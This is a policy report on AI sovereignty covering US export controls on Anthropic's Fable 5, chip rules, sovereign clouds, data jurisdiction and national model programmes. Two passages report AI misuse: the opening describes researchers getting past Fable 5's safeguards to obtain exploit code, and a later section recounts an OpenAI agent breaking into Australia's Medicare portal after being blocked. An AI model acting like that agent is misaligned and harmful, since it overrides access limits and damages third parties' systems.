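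When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported misuse in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead.

### What the government was worried about

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

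Anthropic considered the problem minor. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers, who could download Kimi. Anthropic isn't a neutral tester, but the government's case is hard to check. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. When members of Congress questioned him in July, he said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026) and had not gone through a review by other departments.

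Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process with clear, fair and technically grounded rules. It said applying the standard used in June to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Whoever was right, allies had done nothing to provoke the order.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the first such request before an American model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 partners, each of which needed government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI promised a wider release within weeks and objected to making the arrangement permanent, because it kept the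 best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them".

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restrictions voluntary. They followed an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can choose to show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. Foreign customers have even less recourse against a voluntary restriction, since there is no order to challenge in court.

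### How allies reacted

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of such models but called its response "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment, so wider access was in Washington's interest. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that the leaders also discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use the restricted models.

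Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). But Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. AI Frontiers expected little short-term harm, since European public services didn't yet depend heavily on the leading American models and other models could do most of the same work.

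### Is an answer an export?

The US Commerce Department usually sets export controls through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling the company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The use of such a letter against a running AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely doesn't count as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that House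 members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The letter was also unusual in its geographical reach. The order applied to Canadians and Germans as much as to Russians, although one of its two legal grounds was a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security.

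American export law treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But it requires a "release" of the technology, and someone who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds one possible defence, that access makes distillation possible, weak because the regulations don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in America as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein is more generous and thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, at least on its face.

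An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal case offers little protection, because users can lose access to the model in an evening, while a court may take months to rule.

### Three changes to the chip rules in two years

Chip controls work more slowly, but foreign buyers have had almost as much trouble predicting them. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies would be able to buy advanced chips without the new licences. Most other countries would get a national quota measured in total processing power, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls an unprecedented step. The third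 tier, made up of China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, was largely shut out. The rule split the EU, putting western members in the first tier and much of eastern Europe in the second.

American companies and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. Buyers then spent 18 months unsure which parts still applied. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

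The new rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. A seller anywhere needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for a modern AI data centre, and linked data centres count together towards it.

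The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cites the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers and users with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

Suppose a Malaysian telecoms company and Microsoft order the same chips for neighbouring sites outside Kuala Lumpur. The telecoms company's supplier now needs a licence, and Microsoft's probably doesn't. Malaysia can still have plenty of computing power on its soil, but hosting an American company's chips will be easier than owning its own. This is a serious problem for a government that wanted its own data centre in case Washington cut off access.

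The rule requires a licence but doesn't ban access, and the Commerce Department may approve most applications. It is only weeks old, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Affected governments may find it hard to know whom to lobby, since *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The announcement explains the controls on remote access but doesn't mention the five countries.

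American law also applies to chips after delivery. If a Thai operator bought chips for local customers and later wants to rent out more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington can't easily disable the chips they already have, but it can block them from buying more.

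### Refusals, requests and drones

A supplier can also refuse service without any government telling it to. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships off Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate the Starlink satellite network there. Gupta (2026) notes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Ukraine had no standing to compel Musk to activate it. A ministry with an ordinary account at an AI company is in much the same position.

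Sometimes a government can cut off foreign access just by asking a company to do it. Gupta reports that the imaging company Planet Labs agreed in 2026 to withhold satellite pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone indefinitely, at the White House's request. Access can also be lost through physical attack, which no licence or contract covers. During the same war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

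Gupta also worries about a "soft kill switch", where a provider slows a service down, makes its answers less accurate or quietly substitutes an older model. Gupta gives no example of this happening to an AI customer, and a provider would have to hide it from a lot of people. It would still be hard to prove, because providers often change their models for innocent reasons. A customer could check for it by running the same private test questions every week and keeping the scores.

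Access to open-weight models is vulnerable in different ways. China's proposed approval system for sharing frontier models abroad would approve open-source technology automatically, but once companies have to file for approval, a ministry can start refusing it. The United States could make Chinese models harder to use by extending its restriction on DeepSeek beyond federal purchasing.

A broader American ban could affect companies that have never sold anything to the US government. A Portuguese bank with a branch in New York, for example, might have to stop using a Chinese model on its own server in Lisbon if Washington made this a condition of doing business in America. The US has penalised foreign firms in a similar way over trade with Iran. Woodward and Rogoyski are right to call the open-weight fallback both more capable and "more politically exposed" than people assume.

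### What nobody can take back

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a crate of chips with serial numbers. The argument holds for published weights, since anyone can copy the file and no government can find every copy. But when customers reach a model over the internet, the developer's servers are the chokepoint, and in June a single letter to one company was enough to cut off foreign access.

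| What the country has | What others can stop | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a foreign model | The whole service, within hours | Its own records and software |
| Downloaded open weights | New versions, and perhaps legal use by firms with American business | A working copy |
| Installed American chips | Replacements, and some changes of use | The computing power it already has |
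| American chips on order | Delivery | Nothing, apart from any refund |

Downloading good open weights before a crisis is worthwhile, even if nobody plans to use them soon, because a few terabytes of storage cost very little.

### Aberration or pattern?

The June controls, which lasted 18 days, were arguably an aberration. They barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, and AI Frontiers, which correctly predicted a quick settlement, wrote that keeping the controls in place would be like telling the company to stop developing models. Anthropic was also in a feud with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. A company on better terms with the government would plausibly have been given a warning and a week to fix the filter.

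OpenAI had better relations with the US government than Anthropic did. According to Gupta, it had stepped in to replace Anthropic at the Pentagon within hours, but the White House still limited OpenAI's next model.

The main reason to expect restraint is money, as Macron pointed out, but the immediate loss from a short shutdown is small. Anthropic passed $65 billion in annual sales in 2026, and at that rate its entire revenue for 18 days would be about $3.2 billion. The actual loss must have been much lower, since its other models stayed on sale and Fable 5 was only three days old. The larger loss would come over years as foreign buyers moved elsewhere, but officials rushing to respond to what they think is a cyber weapon probably won't give that much weight. The risk of long-term damage may still have helped end the controls. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick resolution because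 a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

Washington's later actions look more like a pattern. In July, Kessler told Congress that developers now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. The same month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, the administration wanted to review new models before British government testers saw them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which suggests that other allies would have to wait too.

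The White House dropped that demand within about three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The November chip rule then tightened controls again for five countries, but it also formally scrapped the quotas the Diffusion Rule would have set for most of the world. Since June, the American government seems to have found a useful power and kept changing its mind about how to use it, rather than moving steadily towards cutting allies off.

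The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls the June order a step towards "the practical normalisation of access cut-offs". This seems too strong for models already on general sale, since most later interventions determined who got a new model first. Companies have sold access to large language models for about six years, and the US government has recalled a publicly available model once. But for most of that time no model was good enough at hacking for anyone to want to recall it, so the low rate is weak evidence that recalls will stay rare.

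A government should therefore plan for losing access to a model for several weeks without notice, and for routinely getting the newest cyber models late. An open-weight fallback can keep ordinary office work going during an outage, but it helps much less with late access. Even before any letter was sent, the EU was about two months behind the first American users of Mythos Preview.

### Does any ally have a guarantee?

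As of early December 2026, no ally appears to have a public, standing guarantee of access to American frontier models. The most promising idea was the G7's "trusted partners" scheme, which Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute, describes only as a proposal under consideration. The White House runs a trusted-partner programme that gives companies early access to new models, but its rules are unclear even to American companies that want to join, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

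In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) mentions no promise to keep supplying models to one another. Britain's testers can see new models early again, but this doesn't give British hospitals the right to use them, and the White House could repeat its September request. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access when it lifted the June controls. Commerce could therefore send another letter cutting off access, even to customers who have a contract with the developer.

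The Diffusion Rule's list of 18 allies was probably the closest thing to a written assurance, though it mainly concerned chips. Four months after issuing the rule, Washington announced that it would drop it without ever having enforced it. This didn't hurt the 18 allies, because the new limits on other countries were dropped too, but it shows that such a list offers little protection when the next administration can drop it. An exemption for named allies in an act of Congress would be harder to remove. The House's bill on remote access would be an obvious place for one, since it would give Commerce clear authority over the kind of access the department cut off in June.

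## What domestic data centres and data rules protect

No ally is guaranteed access to American models, so many governments are spending on data centres on their own soil, which they can control more directly. They often add rules that keep sensitive data inside these centres. How much this helps the hospital in Lisbon depends on who runs the data centre and where its software and chips come from.

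### What governments are building

CNAS has tracked government-backed projects since 2023 in its Sovereign AI Index. The second version, from August 2026, lists 185, while CNAS's accompanying article, *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), counts 184 in 67 countries. Infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, makes up 59 per cent of the projects, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Governments increasingly favour infrastructure, which made up 80 per cent of new projects in the first half of 2026.

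The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds.

These totals are rough. CNAS adds up announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because its source documents don't consistently separate them. Some projects publish no budget, so a government that discloses little can appear to spend less than it does. The project count also gives every project equal weight. An Oracle-run cloud in Abu Dhabi with a budget of $3.54 billion counts the same as a €25 million addition of 112 AMD chips to a French supercomputer. The index is useful for seeing what governments are attempting, but it doesn't reliably measure how much computing power they have.

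More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. Nvidia is the named chip supplier for 45 per cent of infrastructure projects, but its real share is probably higher because some entries list no chip supplier. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April, though some of these may have undisclosed partners.

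Nvidia has done a lot to encourage this spending. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Sales to such projects reportedly now bring in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. Their survey for Stanford HAI covers what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments under the label of sovereignty. It concludes that these products do give countries more control, but often rearrange their dependence on the same companies. (Stanford HAI has received money from all of these companies except OpenAI, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. They say they worked independently.)

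### Four ways to host the same service

Suppose the Lisbon hospital can choose where to run the AI that summarises its patients' records. It could use an American company's data centre in Portugal, or a "sovereign cloud", where a local firm runs the American company's software. It could also run an open-weight model in a nationally owned data centre with American chips, or in a government facility with no connection to the internet.

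| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can halt the service | If the vendor withholds updates | If Washington refuses new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud region in Portugal | The American company, and American authorities through it | The company, or Washington by ordering it to | The hospital can do nothing | Unlikely, since the owner is American |
| Sovereign cloud with a local operator | The local operator and Portuguese authorities | The local operator | Service continues, but security gets worse | Existing chips keep working until they fail |
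| Nationally owned data centre | The owner and Portuguese authorities | The owner | Chip software gets old, but the model still runs | Existing chips keep working until they fail |
| Offline government facility | Cleared staff | The government | The same, with less risk of attack | Existing chips keep working until they fail |

An American cloud region is the easiest option to set up. Providers can add what they call sovereignty controls, which keep data and processing within a chosen area. But these controls did not preserve access in June 2026, when customers lost Anthropic's newest models, including through the big cloud platforms.

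France has gone furthest with local operators. Thales, a French defence company, owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology, and a joint venture called Bleu runs Microsoft's. Both are seeking SecNumCloud certification, France's highest standard for cloud security. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its other data centres and has only EU-resident staff, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower. Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on it, according to a paper on The Republic of Agora (2025).

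The weak point of a sovereign cloud is updates. If Google withdrew, S3NS could probably keep the machines running for a while, but it would have trouble writing the next security patch itself. Attackers can now use open models to turn published fixes into working exploits, so an unpatched cloud could become too dangerous to connect to the internet long before it stopped working. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) distinguishes autonomy, which is control over AI, from resilience, which is the ability to keep it running through a shock. A sovereign cloud gives the hospital a fair amount of autonomy but perhaps only a few months of resilience.

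A nationally owned data centre offers more resilience, provided the country can run the model inside it on its own. Chatham House credits domestic data centres with "partial sovereignty gains" even if foreign firms build them. The main problem is getting the chips. Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls on Nvidia chips badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Switching to AMD or Intel would mean rewriting a lot of software, and both are also American companies.

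Offline facilities mostly serve defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Amazon has built one for British intelligence agencies, and the Malaysian company DNeX runs another with Google's technology. Being offline doesn't make chips easier to buy, and Malaysia is one of the five countries whose chip orders have needed an American licence since November. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that all of these systems are as disconnected as their vendors claim. An offline facility would be awkward for a hospital, which constantly exchanges records with laboratories and family doctors.

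### Whose law applies to the records

Data residency means keeping data physically inside a country. OpenAI now offers it in Europe and Asia, which helps customers comply with local rules. But it doesn't determine which country's courts can demand the data.

The usual worry is the CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018 after a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that it didn't apply to a server in Ireland. Congress settled the question by requiring providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. These providers can include European companies that do enough business in America.

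Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, a foreign court order isn't enough to justify sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it. An American cloud company served with a US warrant for a Lisbon patient's records might therefore have to break one law or the other. It could ask an American judge to cancel the warrant, but the CLOUD Act's special procedure for such conflicts applies only to countries that have an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one, and the EU began negotiating its own in 2019.

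A hospital probably has little reason to worry about the American government getting its data. American prosecutors normally need a judge's approval to get the contents of someone's files, and few of them are interested in foreign patients' routine medical records. A defence ministry has more reason to worry, partly because American intelligence agencies have used separate and broader powers to get foreigners' data from American companies.

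The companies don't really deny the legal risk. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that the company couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that American law still applies. Going to court also protects privacy better than it protects continuity of service, as the June order showed.

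Encryption can give a customer better protection. With Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, customers can keep the encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access whenever they like. If a court then demanded a hospital's stored records, Microsoft could hand over only encrypted data.

This works well for an archive but less well for AI, because the server has to decrypt a record for a model to summarise it. While the text is decrypted, someone who controls the server might be able to copy it. A technique called confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping the data encrypted in the computer's memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the chip. The hospital then has to trust the chip's designer, which is usually American as well, but no longer has to trust every administrator at the cloud company. Even if the hospital holds the keys, the provider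 can still shut down the service by turning off the machines.

### What localisation rules cost

American companies' sovereign clouds cost more and are harder to operate than their ordinary clouds, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Customers seem willing to pay, since the research firm Gartner expected spending on sovereign clouds to grow by 35.6 per cent in 2026, as CIO Dive reports.

The cost to a whole economy is harder to estimate. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, simulated the effects of data rules that seven economies had passed or proposed. It estimated losses ranging from 0.1 per cent of GDP in India to 1.7 per cent in Vietnam, with 0.4 per cent for the EU. The EU figure is not far below the yearly cost of Leicht's frontier project. But the study did not measure actual losses, and it long predates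 the use of chatbots to process patient records.

A 2021 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank with funding from technology companies, used historical data and found that when a country's data rules became one point stricter on the foundation's scale, its productivity fell by 2.9 per cent and its trade output by 7 per cent over five years. Those numbers seem too large to be the effect of data rules alone. Governments that restrict data often restrict other things at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate.

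Both estimates are for rules that cover much of the economy. A rule that applied only to health and tax records would cost much less, because most companies could keep using any cloud they liked. The hospital would still have fewer suppliers and might wait longer for new models.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's seven planned gigafactories are a good test of how much of this infrastructure gets built. Of the planned €30 billion, about €10 billion is meant to come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). But the EU has firmly committed only around €1 billion, which member states should match (Open Future, 2026, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*). That makes roughly €2 billion of public money, or 7 per cent of the €30 billion. Any more from the EU depends on its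 next long-term budget.

Four of the sites would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000, and the chips will still be American. A medium-sized site can start with the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips and expand later, so it may open well before most of its computing power is installed.

If each of these chips used as much electricity as those in Leicht's frontier project, all seven sites together would draw 1 to 1.2 gigawatts, less than a twentieth of the power capacity American AI data centres had by July 2026. Stan reports that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI computing power but still leave it far behind the United States.

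The timetable has slipped several times. EuroHPC JU, the EU body in charge of public supercomputers, planned to open the call for bids in "February 2026 or later" and opened it on 30 July. Bids were due on 12 November, but the organisers extended the deadline a week beforehand. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists both 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

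The Commission wants the sites to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Agence Europe reported before the extension that winners would have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating. A consortium that signed in April 2027 and took the full 18 months would open in October 2028, so the winners can still meet the mid-2028 target, but only if they finish sooner than required.

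The EU and its member states will buy computing time at these sites from the consortia, rather than simply own the sites. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, describes these purchases as an anchor for private investment. Eighteen member states have signed up. This is a sensible way to share the cost, but a government that wants a gigafactory as a fallback needs a contract that gives its hospitals priority in an emergency over private customers, such as car companies, that may already have booked the machines.

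Europe already has smaller public systems that work. JUPITER, in Germany, is one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, and France's Alice Recoque should follow in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC JU also oversees 19 "AI factories", which already offer start-ups and small companies free support, including help with fine-tuning models. The gigafactories are meant for training frontier models, which very few European companies do, so finding enough users may be as hard as finding the money.

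### Britain's public computers

Britain has opened a substantial public AI computer, but it is small compared with the gigafactories. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, began full operation in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It cost £225 million and draws about 5 megawatts. Researchers and small companies can apply to use it.

The rest of the British programme has been less steady. In August 2024 a new government dropped £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. It has also promised to expand public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030, most of which has yet to be delivered.

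Isambard-AI is useful for research and for testing models, but the government didn't design it to answer taxpayers' questions continuously. With advance preparation, it could probably run a large open-weight model in an emergency, but its researchers would then have to stop work. The Treasury might find it cheaper to buy a few servers for this purpose.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

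In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Rules about where data is kept would have made no difference to this incident.

OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the model lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. When the portal blocked its requests, the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server.

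The damage appears to have been minor. The portal holds statistics rather than patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators had found no sign of access to personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident may have affected three other government systems.

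An Australian agency ran the portal under Australian law, but the agent could still attack it because the portal had to answer requests from the internet. A nationally owned data centre running the same software would have had the same weakness. An offline facility would have stopped the agent, but the agency couldn't have used it to publish statistics.

Local control did help Australian security staff investigate the breach, since they could examine the server without a foreign company's permission, but it did not help them detect it. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs by its agents, and emailed Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to a public address for security tips, and staff at the responsible agency, Services Australia, first saw it almost 36 hours later.

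Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger from AI in cyber security comes from how people deploy and contain models. Any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. This would have meant stopping an agent with reduced safeguards from probing other people's websites at OpenAI, and fixing the flaw in the portal and watching for unusual commands on the server at Services Australia. A government could fund a lot of this work for the price of one data centre.

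## What national model programmes have produced

About a third of the projects in the CNAS index build or adapt an AI model. They range from a Swiss canton's translation system to a South Korean contest to build models that perform 95 per cent as well as the world's best.

### Two ways to make a national model

To train a model from scratch, a developer collects trillions of tokens of text, chooses a design, and runs thousands of chips for weeks until the model is good at predicting the next token. In a shorter second phase, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and use tools.

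The Korean telecoms company SK Telecom planned to train its 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1, on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). At an expected 384 trillion operations per second per chip, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips ran slower than planned, so the company soon increased the number to 1,536. Pre-training took about 73 days, or roughly 2.6 million chip-hours. If a chip cost $2 to $4 an hour to rent, which is only a guess, the run cost $5 million to $10 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The run was small by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about eight times as many operations to train.

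The alternative is to download a foreign open-weight model and fine-tune it on national data, which Woodward and Rogoyski expect to cost under $10 million. The country gets most of the base model's abilities without paying to train it, but it also takes on that model's licence and weaknesses, and depends on someone publishing a successor. Open successors may become harder to find. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, notes that Meta considers its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form and that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach. A country that fine-tunes can at least change suppliers. Chavez lists Bulgaria's BgGPT among the projects built on Mistral, while the version at the country's revenue agency uses Google's Gemma.

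Training from scratch avoids reliance on one base model, but developers still borrow heavily from others' work. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026), most of the English web text for the company's second model came from a collection that Nvidia published. Stronger open models helped generate the synthetic training data, and the design uses a technique from DeepSeek. Foreign suppliers could not cut off access to the finished model, but the next version would be harder to make without foreign research and Nvidia's chips.

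### What the index counts

CNAS counted about 63 model projects in June 2026. Of these, 21, or a third, train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS's accompanying article puts the share at about 40 per cent, perhaps because it includes projects that combine training from scratch with another method.

Only 25 projects disclose a base model, and Meta's Llama appears in 14 of them. CNAS finds that three-fifths of the foreign base models are American, with Mistral and Gemma tied for second behind Llama. Chinese base models were rare before 2025 but are now used in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Thailand.

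About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and CNAS says all of them are far behind the frontier. However, in the January data that Chavez analysed, 43 of 50 projects had released their weights or promised to, so a country can sometimes use another country's national model instead of paying for its own.

### South Korea's contest

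South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to find the country's most capable home-grown model (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The science ministry chose five teams and dropped two in January 2026, including one led by Naver, the country's main search company. In August it dropped Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined late, and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

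Motif's model scored highest of the four on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that its 47 points put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the US and China. The ministry said Motif lost because its model was less usable and less widely applicable.

The three models that went through were much further from the target. The index was worth 25 of the contest's 100 points. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that Motif earned 11.9 of these and the four teams averaged 9.48. If the ministry divided each index score by four, as Motif's result suggests, the other three models averaged about 35 on the index. The best closed model had scored 60 in June, and 95 per cent of that is 57, though an index score isn't a percentage of ability.

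SK Telecom trained A.X K2, its entry for that round, on 512 Nvidia B200 chips over about 70 days. It compared the model with six foreign open-weight models but no closed ones.

| Test | A.X K2 | Best foreign model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics (Apex) | 45.8% | 28.1% (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| Korean professional knowledge (KMMLU-Pro) | 80.5% | 78.8% (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| Korean language and culture (CLIcK) | 91.6% | 89.6% (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
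| Korean linguistics (KoBALT) | 73.0% | 75.3% (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| Terminal work (Terminal Bench) | 36.0% | 65.9% (Kimi K2.6) |
| Professional tasks (GDPval, Elo points) | 1,031 | 1,257 (GLM-5.1) |

The mathematics result is impressive. The Korean results are weaker support for a national model, because DeepSeek-V4 Flash is free, has fewer than half as many parameters, and either beats A.X K2 or scores within two points of it. Big Chinese developers evidently don't neglect Korean. On professional tasks, the 226-point gap means graders would prefer GLM-5.1's work to A.X K2's about 79 per cent of the time. On terminal work, A.X K2 came last among the models tested, which matters to companies that want AI agents to write and run code.

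Upstage has a better argument on cost. According to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company's 250-billion-parameter model roughly matches the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Korean office work. At four bits per parameter, Upstage's model takes up about 125 gigabytes and DeepSeek's about 800. A ministry that mostly needs Korean letters and reports could therefore run Upstage's model on far fewer chips. The performance comparison is Upstage's own, so a ministry should repeat it on its own documents first.

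The contest also gave Korean engineers practice that they couldn't have got from fine-tuning. While working on A.X K1, SK Telecom's engineers roughly tripled the useful work they got from each chip, mostly by changing how they divided the model among the chips. A.X K2 was trained on less text, but it more than doubled its predecessor's score on GDPval and more than tripled it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Some of that improvement came from better foreign data and models rather than experience. Still, the engineers would be useful to almost any later Korean project, including one that only adapts foreign models.

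### Sarvam and the IndiaAI Mission

The case for a national model is stronger in India, where many people speak languages with little written material online. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 100 billion rupees ($1.14 billion), according to Singh and Sengupta. It pays for shared computing power and supports private developers such as Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, reports that the mission had 38,000 chips by early 2026, all from American companies.

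Sarvam fine-tuned a Mistral model in 2025, then went to the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 with models it had trained from scratch, the larger of which has 105 billion parameters. Its work is meant to cover 22 Indian languages in text, speech and images. Joshi writes that rural patients can use Sarvam's technology over WhatsApp to get medical advice, book appointments and consult doctors, even with a poor connection.

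This could be a large improvement for a patient who speaks Santali and can't read well. The model has to understand the patient's speech and avoid giving dangerous advice, but general benchmarks provide little evidence of either ability. A useful test would compare Sarvam with Google's and OpenAI's speech systems on recordings from rural clinics, and count how often each one missed a symptom or gave bad advice.

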